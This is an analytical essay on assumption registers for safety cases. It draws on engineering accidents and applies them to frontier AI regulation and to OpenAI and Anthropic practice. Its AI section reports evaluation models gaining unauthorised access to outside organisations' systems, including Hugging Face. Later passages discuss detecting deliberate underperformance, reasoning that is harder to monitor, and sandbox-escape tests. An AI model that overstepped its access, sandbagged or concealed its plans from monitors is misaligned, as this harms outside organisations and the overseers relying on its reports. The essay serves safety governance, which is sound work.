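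TEPCO's own staff then produced a higher figure. Greenpeace's *Lessons from Fukushima* says a 2008 company study found that a tsunami of more than 10 metres could hit the plant. It says that company officials dismissed the result as "unrealistic", and that TEPCO told the regulator about it only four days before the disaster. Greenpeace campaigns against nuclear power, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also criticised how TEPCO handled the new estimates. International Business Times quotes the agency's finding that TEPCO took no interim measures, and that the regulator did not require it to act promptly.

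Press coverage reproduced by ICSF reports that TEPCO had decided further studies were needed. Waiting for better evidence meant accepting the risk in the meantime, although this was a natural reaction to an uncertain estimate, and a huge sea wall would have been hard to justify with one calculation. Suppose, for illustration, that the new study implied a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a wave that would damage the reactor core. That is 100 in 100,000, or 20 times the limit in Drouin and colleagues' example of a nuclear risk calculation. Even if TEPCO thought the study had only a one in ten chance of being right, the risk would still have been 10 in 100,000, twice the limit.

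An assumption register would have helped only if it had said how to respond to a higher estimate. For example, it could have required that any credible estimate above 6.1 metres reach the regulator within a month, and that the operator protect the emergency generators within a year unless further work showed the estimate was wrong. The plant's emergency diesel generators were not adequately protected, and protecting them would probably have cost much less than a sea wall. TEPCO treated uncertainty about the estimate as a reason to wait, but such a rule would have made it a reason to take temporary precautions.

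A broader belief made waiting seem safe. The IAEA described a "basic assumption in Japan", built up over decades, that the technical design of nuclear plants was robust enough to protect them. An earlier IAEA mission had found too few layers of protection against tsunamis, as one would expect if engineers had not seriously considered what would happen when the sea exceeded the design height. According to the International House of Japan (2026), the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body, recommended "cultivating a questioning attitude and challenging assumptions". This is good advice, but it is hard to put in a register, because no single owner can supply a questioning attitude for the rest of the company.

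### AI tests that reached live systems

When OpenAI and Anthropic test how well their models can hack, they reduce or remove some of the safeguards that protect released models. Anthropic does this to measure what the underlying model can do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that testing models this way "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained", which clearly states a load-bearing assumption. That assumption proved false at both companies in 2026, when their models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

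Anthropic told its models in writing that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between the company and an outside partner that ran the test environment, and neither organization knew. The written statement probably made matters worse, since the models mostly took the real systems they found to be part of the exercise. An untested assumption can mislead the system under test as well as the people running the test.

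Anthropic found the problem only when it searched 141,006 past test runs, after OpenAI had disclosed its own incident. Six runs had reached real organisations, with the earliest incidents in April. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic was initially able to contact had noticed. Reading 1,000 of the runs at random would have given Anthropic only about a 4% chance of finding any of the six. Checking the test environment itself would have been much more effective, and Anthropic says that careful checks of internet access before the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

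OpenAI had evidence against the assumption well before the serious breach. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that an internal team observed disallowed internet access in late May. The company did not yet understand the wider implications when it dealt with a related security problem in early July, and it resumed the tests afterwards. Later that month, its models compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's technical report shows that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

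A register might have helped by naming one person as the owner of the assumption that test machines could not reach the internet. The team that saw this assumption fail in May would then have known whom to tell. The entry could also have required all similar tests to stop after a single unexplained connection. If harmless faults were common, this rule would often interrupt testing, and staff might stop reporting them. But it would not have required anyone to foresee what the models would do with the access.

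### Never written, untested or contradicted

The cases contain at least eight assumptions, which are worth separating because an accident often depends on more than one. The last column gives a judgement about what might have helped, which no inquiry tested.

| Assumption | What people had done with it | Group | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nimrod: the aircraft is safe anyway | Believed it without arguing for it | Never written | Reviewers told to look for ways it could fail |
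| Ariane 501: the backup will survive the first unit's fault | Left it implicit in the shutdown rule | Never written | Asking what could disable both units |
| Ariane 501: the velocity value stays within its limit | Agreed it, but obscured it in the documentation | Written but untested | A test with the new trajectory |
| 737 MAX: pilots will respond correctly | Used it in the hazard assessment | Written but untested in realistic conditions | Simulator tests with all the alerts |
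| Nimrod: an explosion is improbable | Used it to close a hazard | Written but untested | Independent evidence before closure |
| Anthropic: the test has no internet access | Stated it in the model's instructions | Written but untested | A connection check before each test |
| Fukushima Daiichi: no tsunami will exceed the design height | Designed the plant around it | Contradicted by evidence | Temporary protection while studies continued |
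| OpenAI: isolation controls will hold | Relied on it while running the tests | Contradicted by evidence | A rule to stop after unexplained access |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Outside reviewers could not realistically find Ariane's velocity assumption, so for them it was effectively unwritten. "Contradicted" also covers different kinds of behaviour. Greenpeace accuses TEPCO's officials of dismissing and concealing an unwelcome result, whereas OpenAI says its staff did not understand what they had seen.

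Even if Ariane's velocity assumption moves to the first group, people in five of the eight examples already knew what they were relying on. If a rule had only required them to list those assumptions, they could have complied without further thought. The rule would need to make them test the assumptions under realistic conditions or act on evidence against them.

Listing assumptions should be most useful for the ones nobody wrote down, but these were the hardest to list. The unwritten assumptions in the Nimrod and Ariane cases came from shared attitudes about the Nimrod's long service and about what causes rockets to fail. A direct request for assumptions might not have brought out either one, but more specific questions could have worked better. If someone had asked an Ariane engineer what single fault could disable both guidance units, the engineer might well have thought of the software.

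### What accident reports leave out

People who study only accidents don't see the false assumptions that someone caught in time. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board said that reviews on a project of that size successfully deal with "literally thousands of problems and potential failures". Its report describes the one that got through and led to the explosion, which could have happened even if the reviews were very effective.

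The same problem affects any attempt to judge registers from accidents. Imagine 1,000 projects, each with one false assumption that will cause an accident unless somebody catches it. Half the projects keep a register and catch 400 of their 500 false assumptions. The other half catch 250. Of the 350 accidents that follow, 100, or 29%, happen on projects with a register. A critic could point to 100 accidents that a register failed to prevent, although registers had cut accidents on those projects by 60%.

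The figure would still be 29% if registers had no effect and 29% of projects kept one. To tell whether registers have an effect, an investigator would also need to know how many projects kept registers and avoided an accident, and whether those projects were already more careful than the rest.

Hindsight also makes the failed assumption look easier to spot than it was. Investigators know which assumption failed and can trace it through the documents to the moment when someone should have questioned it, but the engineers had to pick it out from all the others, many of which looked just as doubtful and turned out to be true. Even leaving the velocity value unprotected had been safe on Ariane 4, because that rocket's trajectory kept the value within its limit.

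## Whether reviewers notice missing or weak assumptions

Unlike an accident investigator, a reviewer reads a safety case without knowing which assumption will fail. A safety case for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents. A register is useful only if it changes what the reviewer notices and then decides.

### Two reviewers and three safety cases

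Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, suspected that faulty reasoning was common in safety arguments. They found eight publicly available arguments and chose three that non-specialists could follow. Two of them independently read each argument and marked any reasoning they thought was faulty, then compared notes and agreed on a final set of problems.

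| Safety case | What they read | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | 9 pages of GSN | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 22 pages of text | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing European airspace as a single system | 2 pages of GSN | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

Both reviewers found only eight of the 45 problems. This overlap follows from the published totals, and the table omits one problem that the reviewers later withdrew. The figure overstates their agreement because one faulty inference appeared 15 times in the first case. Reviewer B marked every instance, while Reviewer A marked four and ignored the rest. If the repeated inference counts once, the two reviewers found 15 different problems in that case and had one in common.

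The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many problems both reviewers missed. In the airspace management case, Reviewer B found four of Reviewer A's ten problems, or 40%. If B found 40% of all the problems in the argument, B's eight imply a total of 20, six more than the two reviewers found together. This estimate assumes that the reviewers worked independently and that every problem was equally easy to spot. It would be too low if they shared a blind spot, as the Ariane engineers did about design errors.

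Both reviewers noticed one important unstated premise. Part of the airspace management case was an argument that the whole airspace was safe because each region was safe. The argument left out what happens when a controller hands an aircraft to a colleague in the next region. So reviewers can find an implicit assumption without a register, at least in a two-page argument.

In the radioactive waste case, by contrast, the authors stated their assumption openly. They claimed that the clay was stable enough for the store to meet its safety requirements for at least ten million years, and they assumed that anyone who disturbed the waste in future would have today's technology or something moderately better. Reviewer B found nothing wrong with the case. Greenwell and colleagues point out that unforeseen inventions could make the analysis irrelevant, but they find it hard to imagine how the authors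 could have avoided the assumption. Reviewer B may have just followed the study's rules, since stating an assumption is not a fallacy. A register is meant to draw attention to premises that may be false, and the study did not measure whether reviewers notice such premises.

The counts are weak evidence of how common bad arguments are. The reviewers were two of the paper's authors, who expected to find fallacies and decided between themselves what counted as one. Both airspace cases were preliminary. The reviewers read only their main diagrams, so some of the "missing" evidence may have been elsewhere in the documents. The reviewers' disagreement is more informative, because it does not depend on which of them was right. Part of it may reflect Reviewer A's greater experience with logic, but real review teams also include people with different training.

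Greenwell and colleagues compiled a list of 33 fallacies for reviewers from what they found and five general lists of fallacies. One entry, arguing from ignorance, is directly relevant to the insulin pump. An author commits this fallacy by claiming that engineers have identified all credible hazards because no evidence of others exists. The argument becomes acceptable if the author can cite a thorough search that found no others. A reviewer who had read this entry would know to ask how the pump's engineers had searched. Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials, with students and professional engineers, to test whether the list helps people spot bad arguments.

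### What practitioners report

Studies of practitioners cover more projects but provide less evidence about what reviewers miss. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill's *Current Practices in Constructing and Evaluating Assurance Cases With Applications to Aviation* (2015), a report for NASA, describes twelve uses of assurance cases, a category that includes safety cases as well as arguments about security and other properties. Their follow-up, *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (2017), examines seven claims about the benefits of assurance cases. Two of these claims would also support using registers: that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, and that they improve the allocation of responsibility.

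Habli and colleagues consider the 2017 report a valuable start but do not think it settles whether these claims are true. Its evidence came entirely from published literature, which included very little systematic testing, and from interviews with people about their own work. People who have spent months on a safety case may sincerely believe it made the system safer, but their belief does not show whether reviewers found more weak premises than they would have otherwise.

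*Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) reports interviews with practitioners about how they decide whether to trust a safety argument. The most common methods were peer review, looking for defeaters, and comparing the argument with a checklist. The practitioners generally preferred these to numerical scores. They were reluctant to use formal methods of assessing confidence because of the extra work, inadequate guidance, and doubts about whether the results were objective or trustworthy. Diemert acknowledges that the sample size and interview method limit the findings.

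A register would fit easily into this kind of review, but the complaint about extra work would apply to it too. Peer review can be popular without being thorough. Greenwell and colleagues' two reviewers were peers, and each missed most of what the other found.

### Tables, diagrams and prose

A register is usually a table, whereas GSN puts assumptions in a diagram. Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi report experiments in which master's students understood security risks better from tables than from icon-based diagrams. This modestly supports giving reviewers a table as well as a diagram. However, the students had to understand risks that somebody had already written down. Noticing a missing risk is a different task, and a neat table might make it harder by looking complete.

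*Text vs graphs in argument analysis* had twenty people analyse political debates with a text editor and with a graph editor, and found that each approach had advantages and drawbacks. Political debates are short and familiar compared with a fault tree for a nuclear plant, so the study is weak evidence about which format engineers should use.

More precise notation could also leave fewer people able to object. Graydon warns in *Formal Assurance Arguments* that translating safety arguments into formal logic might limit their audience. The technician who knows that the hospital services its pumps late may be able to correct a plain sentence about servicing but not a logical formula.

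### Prompts that make people look for problems

Intelligence analysts use a key assumptions check, in which they write down the premises behind a judgement, then ask why each one should be true and under what conditions it would fail. In a premortem, a technique associated with the psychologist Gary Klein, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and each member writes down possible reasons.

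Both techniques would be easy to add to a safety review. In a key assumptions check, reviewers challenge each entry in the register. A premortem does not start from the register, so it may be better at finding beliefs that nobody thinks of as assumptions. Engineers who considered the Nimrod "safe anyway" might not have listed that belief, but they could have answered the question "This aircraft has just caught fire in flight. What happened?"

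The quality of the answers is harder to judge in safety work. An intelligence analyst who predicts an election soon learns the result, but a reviewer who warns of a rare equipment failure may wait decades without learning whether the warning was sensible. The number of reasons people produce is a poor measure of quality, since identifying one likely failure that nobody had considered is more useful than listing ten far-fetched ones. Lower confidence is not necessarily an improvement either, because a team that became less confident in every plan would be no better at telling good plans from bad ones.

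Another difference is that analysts often apply these techniques to their own judgements, which they can change on the spot, whereas a safety reviewer usually examines someone else's finished argument and has to persuade its authors to change it.

### Software that raises objections

Researchers have wanted to automate part of this work for at least a decade. Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues pointed out in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* that people review safety arguments by hand and that the expertise this takes is expensive. Language models have since made it easy to produce possible defeaters for an argument written in ordinary English.

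Objections that are easy to produce are not necessarily useful. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) describe growing interest in AI among people who certify aircraft and quote a Federal Aviation Administration roadmap suggesting that software could automatically generate certification documents. They set out to see "whether there was any science behind the buzz".

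A good test must report both how many real weaknesses a tool finds and how many of its objections are worthless. Suppose a safety case has ten serious weaknesses, and a language model raises 200 objections, eight of which each identify a different one. It has found 80% of the weaknesses, but only 4% of its objections are useful. Checking all 200 at six minutes each takes a reviewer 20 hours. If the reviewer gets tired and wrongly dismisses a quarter of the useful ones, six remain. Whether the tool helped depends on how many weaknesses the same reviewer would have found in 20 hours of reading without it.

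Published safety cases are convenient for such tests but may give misleading results. If experts' objections to a case are already online, a model's training data may include them, and the model could repeat them without analysing the argument. Researchers also need a way to score objections that are missing from the experts' list, since these may be worthless or more valuable than any on it. Experts would have to judge these objections without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them.

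Finding weaknesses and ranking them are separate abilities. GPT-4o-mini gave nearly the same probability to seven of Barrett and colleagues' eight defeaters. It is a small model by current standards, and newer ones may do better. But a tool that could not rank its objections would leave reviewers to work out which ones matter most, as a register of 400 unranked entries would.

Habli and colleagues suggest that safety cases may work partly by making engineers understand their system better, and that this might not happen if software wrote them. Listing assumptions may help engineers in the same way. An engineer who has to work out why a test result can be trusted may discover that it can't, and could miss this by accepting a fluent entry from a language model. It seems safer for engineers to write their own list first and then use the software to look for faults in it.

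### Outside reviews of AI risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage risk reports are a rare public example of an outside organisation examining a safety argument about a real AI model. In 2025, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions. Because the reviewer chose what to ask about, the checklist partly avoids the problem that authors list only the assumptions they notice. This approach still depends on the reviewer knowing enough about the company's testing and training to ask the right questions.

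METR also expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its Opus 4.6 report, but a revised text is only weak evidence that a review worked. An author can respond to a doubtful premise by finding better evidence or making a weaker claim, but can also make the wording more reassuring without improving the argument.

The private checklist also makes it hard for outsiders to learn from the exercise. Without publishing sensitive answers, METR and Anthropic could state how many assumptions were on the checklist, how many Anthropic could not confirm, and whether each of those led to a new test, a weaker claim or no change. After several reviews, outsiders could begin to tell from these figures whether asking about assumptions has any effect.

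### An experiment on registers

None of the studies described here gave comparable reviewers the same safety argument with and without a register. Similarly, Graydon and Holloway say in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that little is known about whether software safety standards "work", or even what working would mean.

Habli and colleagues recommend testing rival explanations against each other instead of asking whether a practice has any effect. Two rivals are obvious here. A register may direct reviewers to important premises they would otherwise overlook, or it may reassure them that somebody has already found all the assumptions, so that they stop looking for others. A good experiment therefore needs one weak premise that is on the register and another that is not.

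Suppose the reviewers have to decide whether an AI company has shown that its model cannot reliably carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. As before, the model has failed all 60 test tasks. The company assumes that its testers drew out the model's full ability, although they worked for only 40 hours and did no retraining. It also assumes that the 60 results are independent, but anyone who reads the appendix can see that many of the tasks are near-copies. The researchers prepare three versions of the argument:

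- **Text only:** the assumption about testing appears in the description of the method.
- **List:** the text is the same, with a list of 20 assumptions in no particular order. The assumption about testing is one of them.
- **Register:** the same 20 assumptions appear in order of importance, each with an owner, a status and a link to the claims that depend on it. The most important entries also give the point at which the conclusion would fail.

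No version mentions the assumption that the tasks are independent. The researchers also prepare a sound copy of each version, in which the testing was thorough and the tasks really are different. Without sound copies, a reviewer who objected to everything would get a perfect score.

Each reviewer would read six short safety cases on different subjects, one sound and one weak in each format. The researchers would rotate the formats so that no subject always appeared with a register. They would record which premises each reviewer challenged, how many objections were mistaken, how long the review took, and whether the reviewer approved the case, rejected it or asked for a specific test. They would need to record the decision because a reviewer might notice a weak premise and approve the case anyway.

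The number of reviewers depends on the size of the effect. Suppose 30% of reviewers challenge the testing assumption when it appears only in the text, and a register raises this to 50%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of weak copies that reviewers must read in each format is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 0.2² ≈ 90

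Since every reviewer reads one weak copy in each format, about 90 reviewers should be enough for this comparison. By the same simple calculation, an experiment with 20 reviewers would reliably detect a rise from 30% only if it reached about 70%. Finding 90 experienced safety reviewers would be expensive. Students would be cheaper, but they might rely on a register more than experts do because they know less about what to look for.

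The results for the unlisted premise could reverse the conclusion. Suppose the register raises detection of listed weak premises from 30% to 50% but lowers detection of unlisted ones from 30% to 20%. If authors list 60% of their weak premises, overall detection rises to 38%. If they list only 20%, it falls to 26%. In this example, authors must list more than a third of their weak premises for the register to improve overall detection.

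If the researchers found such a drop, they could test a simple remedy: having reviewers write down their own assumptions, or imagine how the system might fail, before they see the register. This would combine the register with a key assumptions check or a premortem, and would add perhaps an hour to each review.

Short cases would make the experiment practical, but they would probably underestimate how hard it is to spot a premise in a long document. An experiment lasting a few days also could not show whether an owner acts when an assumption fails two years later. Researchers would have to follow real projects to find that out. Habli and colleagues think such case studies are more practical than experiments, since few companies would pay to do the same safety work twice. Researchers could record when each entry in a register changed, who noticed, and whether anyone then changed the safety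 argument or the system. They should also record who raised each problem, because engineers may ignore a correct objection from a junior colleague but act on the same one from a regulator.

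## What a legal requirement for a register would have to specify

The European Union, California and New York have already decided what frontier AI developers must disclose about the risks of their models, without waiting for experiments of this kind. Only the EU comes close to requiring developers to state their assumptions.

### What developers must disclose now

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way for companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signing it is optional, as the chairs who drafted its safety chapter say in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. According to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a guide by the law firm BCLP, signatories must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report describing how they identified, analysed and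 reduced a model's systemic risks before they put the model on the market.

Measure 7.2 of the code comes closest to a rule on assumptions. In the Model Report, the developer has to justify why the risks are acceptable and describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Each such condition negates an assumption. For example, the assumption "outside experts cannot get the model to solve these tasks" becomes the condition "an outside expert gets the model to solve them". If one of the conditions occurs, the developer should update the report. But the measure does not require an owner for each condition or a link to the claims it would undermine, and a developer can comply with a vague condition that nobody could observe.

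California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and transparency reports and to assess catastrophic risks, with civil penalties for violations, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) adds that developers must update the framework every year and report their risk assessments to the state. None of these duties requires developers to state assumptions. Most assumptions would not belong in the framework anyway. As Buhl and colleagues point out, a framework is a company-wide policy, whereas a safety case assesses one system, and whether testers drew out a model's full ability is a question about that model.

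New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists safety plans, transparency reports and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents among the law's requirements. Legislators dropped the third-party audits and whistleblower protections that appeared in earlier drafts. The most useful provision for supporters of registers may be the one that lets a new state office make rules, described in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). Depending on how far its powers extend, that office might be able to require a register without a new statute.

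### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI proposed something more demanding for its own work. The company argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

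*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu Shuqing's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's procedure. A different staff member writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the safety case and independently assesses the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If anyone finds a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must start a plan to pause all the affected runs.

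Bu doesn't mention a register of assumptions, but the dissent report and the pause plan would both make one more effective. The guidelines also have a heading on "residual risk completeness". Mowshowitz comments on this heading in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that he still worries about "the enumeration pattern". He doesn't elaborate, but presumably the worry is that people treat a list of risks as complete once they have dealt with everything on it.

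The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the proposal excludes both internal use and public release. OpenAI deals with released models mainly in its separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with the California and EU rules in mind. The assumption that nobody outside the company can retrain a model matters both during training and after release, so a legally required register would have to follow the model through both stages. Otherwise the staff who rely on the assumption after release might never hear that the training team had stopped believing it.

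### A worked register

The earlier example of a company with 60 test tasks shows what such a law might produce. The company makes three claims:

- **Rate:** the model succeeds at fewer than 10% of cyberattacks of a certain kind.
- **Duration:** it will stay below 10% for as long as it is in use.
- **Release:** it is safe to release, as far as cyberattacks are concerned.

The duration claim depends on the rate claim, and the release claim depends on both. Suppose the company plans to release the model on 1 March 2027. All the details below are invented.

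| Entry | Exact statement | Claims that depend on it | Supporting evidence | Effect if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | A skilled outside team with 200 hours and permission to retrain the model would solve at most one of the 60 tasks. | All three | The company's own team solved none in 40 hours, without retraining | The success rate could exceed 10% |
| Independence | The 60 tasks test at least 46 unrelated skills. | All three | The task writers' own classification | There are too few separate results to support the rate claim |
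| Realism | The model would solve at most two of 20 attacks that an outside security firm has rebuilt from intrusions in the past year. | All three | Staff compared the tasks with published incident reports | The tasks may be harder than real attacks |
| Effort | The model did not fail any of the 60 tasks on purpose. | All three | Two reviewers read its reasoning in every run | The scores may understate its ability |
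| New tools | No publicly available software lets the model solve more than one of the 60 tasks. | Duration, release | Tests with five popular programs | The model may become dangerous after release |
| Completeness | The company's list contains every kind of cyberattack in which the model could help cause over $10 million of damage. | Release | Three staff searched incident reports for two weeks | The model may be unsafe even if the rate claim is true |

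| Entry | Owner | Observation that would invalidate it | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Head of evaluations | Any team solves two tasks within those limits | 15 February 2027, before release |
| Independence | Chief statistician | An outside expert sorts the tasks into fewer than 46 groups | 15 February 2027, before release |
| Realism | Head of security research | The model solves three of the rebuilt attacks | 1 June 2027 |
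| Effort | Head of alignment | Any run shows a plan to fail | 1 June 2027, and after any retraining |
| New tools | Head of product | Anyone solves two tasks with public software | 1 April 2027, then monthly |
| Completeness | Head of threat analysis | Anyone gives a credible example of a missing kind | 1 September 2027 |

The evidence for the elicitation entry is visibly weak, because the company spent a fifth of the specified hours and did no retraining. A regulator could reasonably ask for the outside test before release.

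The limits in different entries also have to fit together. If the model solved none of the tasks, 29 independent results would keep the 95% upper bound below 10%. But the elicitation entry allows one success, so the company needs 46. If separate teams had written the two entries without consulting each other, they might have allowed one success and as few as 29 skills. Both entries could then be true while the upper bound was about 15%, and a rule that tested each entry alone would miss the error.

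The effort entry is the hardest to check because reviewers can find a plan to fail only if it appears in the model's written reasoning. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged in September that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When reasoning is harder to read, anyone checking it is less likely to make the invalidating observation, even if the assumption is false. The owner should therefore also reopen the entry if tests show that the model can conceal a plan.

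### Rewriting a vague entry

A company would more likely begin the realism entry with "The test tasks are broadly representative of real-world attacks." No result could contradict this, because almost any hacking exercise resembles a real attack in some way.

"The tasks are no harder than real attacks" is better, because a model could fail hard tasks and still succeed at an easy attack. But difficulty for people is a poor guide to difficulty for a model, so measuring how long professionals take would not show whether the tasks are harder for the model. The statement has to be about the model's own results: "The model does no better at real attacks than at the tasks."

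Nobody can responsibly test that by attacking real businesses, so the company needs substitutes. It should not choose them itself, which is why the final version has an outside firm rebuild 20 recent intrusions. The limit of two is a compromise. If the model's true success rate were 30%, it would solve three or more of the 20 about 96% of the time. At a true rate of 5%, it would do so about 8% of the time, so false alarms would be fairly rare. The test is much worse at detecting a small excess. At a true rate of 12%, the model would stay within the limit more than half the time.

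### Which assumptions to enter, and who decides

A rule that companies must list every assumption would again produce a register of 400 entries. Limiting the duty to load-bearing assumptions keeps the register short, but somebody has to decide which ones qualify. A company that chooses which alternative to test each assumption against can make almost any assumption look harmless.

The law could reduce this freedom by requiring entries on certain subjects, however the company ranks them. Elicitation, deliberate underperformance, missing threats and changes after release are obvious candidates, since they recur across the published sketches. Companies could still fill these entries with standard phrases, so the law would also have to require each entry to include an observation that would invalidate the assumption. The disadvantage of a fixed list is that it reflects legislators' concerns at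 the time they wrote it.

For everything else, developers know the model best, but they want to release it. It is probably safest to let several people add an entry and let nobody inside the company remove one without telling the regulator. The writer of the dissent report could be one of the people who add entries, but this depends on their feeling free to dissent. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that communications about the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. Mediafax reports that OpenAI accuses the researchers of passing on sensitive information without following procedure, and denies that it fires people for raising concerns. Whoever is right, a dissent report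 is weaker evidence if its author might reasonably fear for their job.

Outsiders do not have that problem, but they need access. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the agreements but objects that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. One of the assessors, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months on four claims. One claim is that if a model tried to subvert its developers, the reasoning behind the attempt would be detectable, which is close to what the effort entry needs. Apollo will also report the questions it could not assess. If the law required a search for missing entries, it could require the same kind of report, so that a regulator could tell a thorough search that found nothing from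 a search of only half the evidence.

### Capping the length

A cap of, say, ten entries would give reviewers a chance to read them all properly. Companies could get round it by joining several assumptions with "and", and then claiming that an entry was still mostly true when one part failed. The law should therefore allow only one assumption per entry. Even then, a complicated model might have 15 load-bearing assumptions, and the company would have to leave out five.

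A better rule would cap only the number of entries that decision-makers must read before approving a release, and put the rest in a ranked annex. An author might push an awkward assumption into the annex, but an outside assessor could move it back.

### Owners with the power to stop a release

Perhaps the owner of each entry should be someone who can suspend the claims that depend on it and whose pay does not depend on the release. If a company could choose anyone, it could name a junior analyst as the owner of every entry. The analyst would take the blame if an assumption failed but could not withdraw a product. Bu reports that under OpenAI's training guidelines, the senior leader in charge of a run is directly responsible for its safety case and for the response to incidents, and safety counts in performance reviews. Such a leader has the authority to act but may also have promised a release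 date.

The law would also need to identify the company that employs the owner. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for compliance in the EU, and OpenAI OpCo LLC in California. A regulator that fined one of these companies might have no power over an owner who worked for the other.

### What reopens the decision

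Regular review dates are easy to enforce but slow to catch changes. Blockport says OpenAI will reconsider at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, and will revise a report sooner if new integrations increase the risk. The day after a review, a hobbyist could publish software that invalidates the register's entry on new tools, so the law would need to require action when somebody observes something that invalidates an entry, as well as on fixed dates.

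The law would also have to specify what the developer must do when an entry appears to fail. Under the EU code, the developer updates a report, but under OpenAI's guidelines the company prepares to stop the affected training. An updated report does little to help anyone the model harms in the meantime. But automatic withdrawal would be expensive if false alarms were common. If each of the six entries had an 8% chance of a false alarm every quarter, independently of the others, the company would face at least one false alarm in about 39% of quarters. A sensible law might require an urgent retest first, and withdrawal only if the retest confirmed the problem or the company missed the retest deadline.

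Companies could game a trigger by setting it so high that nothing would ever reach it. Publishing the effect on the conclusion would expose this, since a reader could see that the rate claim fails at two solved tasks while the company had promised to act only at ten. Companies could also stop measuring. The law could address this by treating an entry as failed if its review date passes without a result. Similarly, under OpenAI's guidelines, a training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time.

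Some searches for observations that would invalidate an assumption can run continuously. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company has its strongest models try to escape to the live internet from the sandboxes in which it trains other models. A successful escape would contradict the assumption that the sandbox holds. Such testing is far better than an annual signature, although the company still designs the tests and decides what counts as an escape.

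### What to publish

A legal requirement would have to specify who can read the register. If companies published every entry in full, outsiders could challenge premises that the regulator had accepted, but attackers could also learn which methods a company had not tested. If only the regulator saw the register, companies could be more candid but less careful. California already divides its disclosures between the public and the state. Companies publish their frameworks and send risk assessments to the state.

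Each register entry could have a public part and a part for the regulator. The public would see the statement, the owner's job, the current status and the claims that depend on it, while the regulator would receive the test methods and detailed evidence. A company that wanted to hide an embarrassing entry might then call the statement sensitive. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI offers a way to limit this. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. A redacted register entry could likewise stay in the table, linked to the release claim, with an outside assessor's note on whether a reader could still judge that claim.

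### Penalties for leaving something out

The penalty for an omission should depend on what the company knew. If the law punished every omission, companies would list everything, and reviewers would again have only six minutes for each entry. But if it punished only omissions that managers knew about, managers would have a reason not to ask. A workable rule would require a documented search and punish companies that skipped it or left out an assumption their own staff had raised. It could also reduce penalties for companies that added a missing entry before anyone else found it. Staff might respond by raising doubts only in conversation, so the dissent report should go to the regulator and management at the same time.

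Existing penalties would be a weak deterrent. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that an amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. The law's extra duties for large developers apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, or about $1.4 million a day, so a first fine would be less than a day's revenue. Suspending a release until the company corrected its register would be a much stronger deterrent. It would also avoid the argument about what managers knew, because the regulator would need to show only that the entry was missing.

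### The case for leaving registers voluntary

The simplest objection is the burden on developers. OpenAI says that its new requirements, including safety cases, slow the release of its models. The six-entry register would take a day or two to write, but it commits the company to 200 hours of work by an outside team, 20 rebuilt attacks and monthly retests. This would be harder for a smaller developer, although the laws in California and New York already apply their heaviest duties only to large companies.

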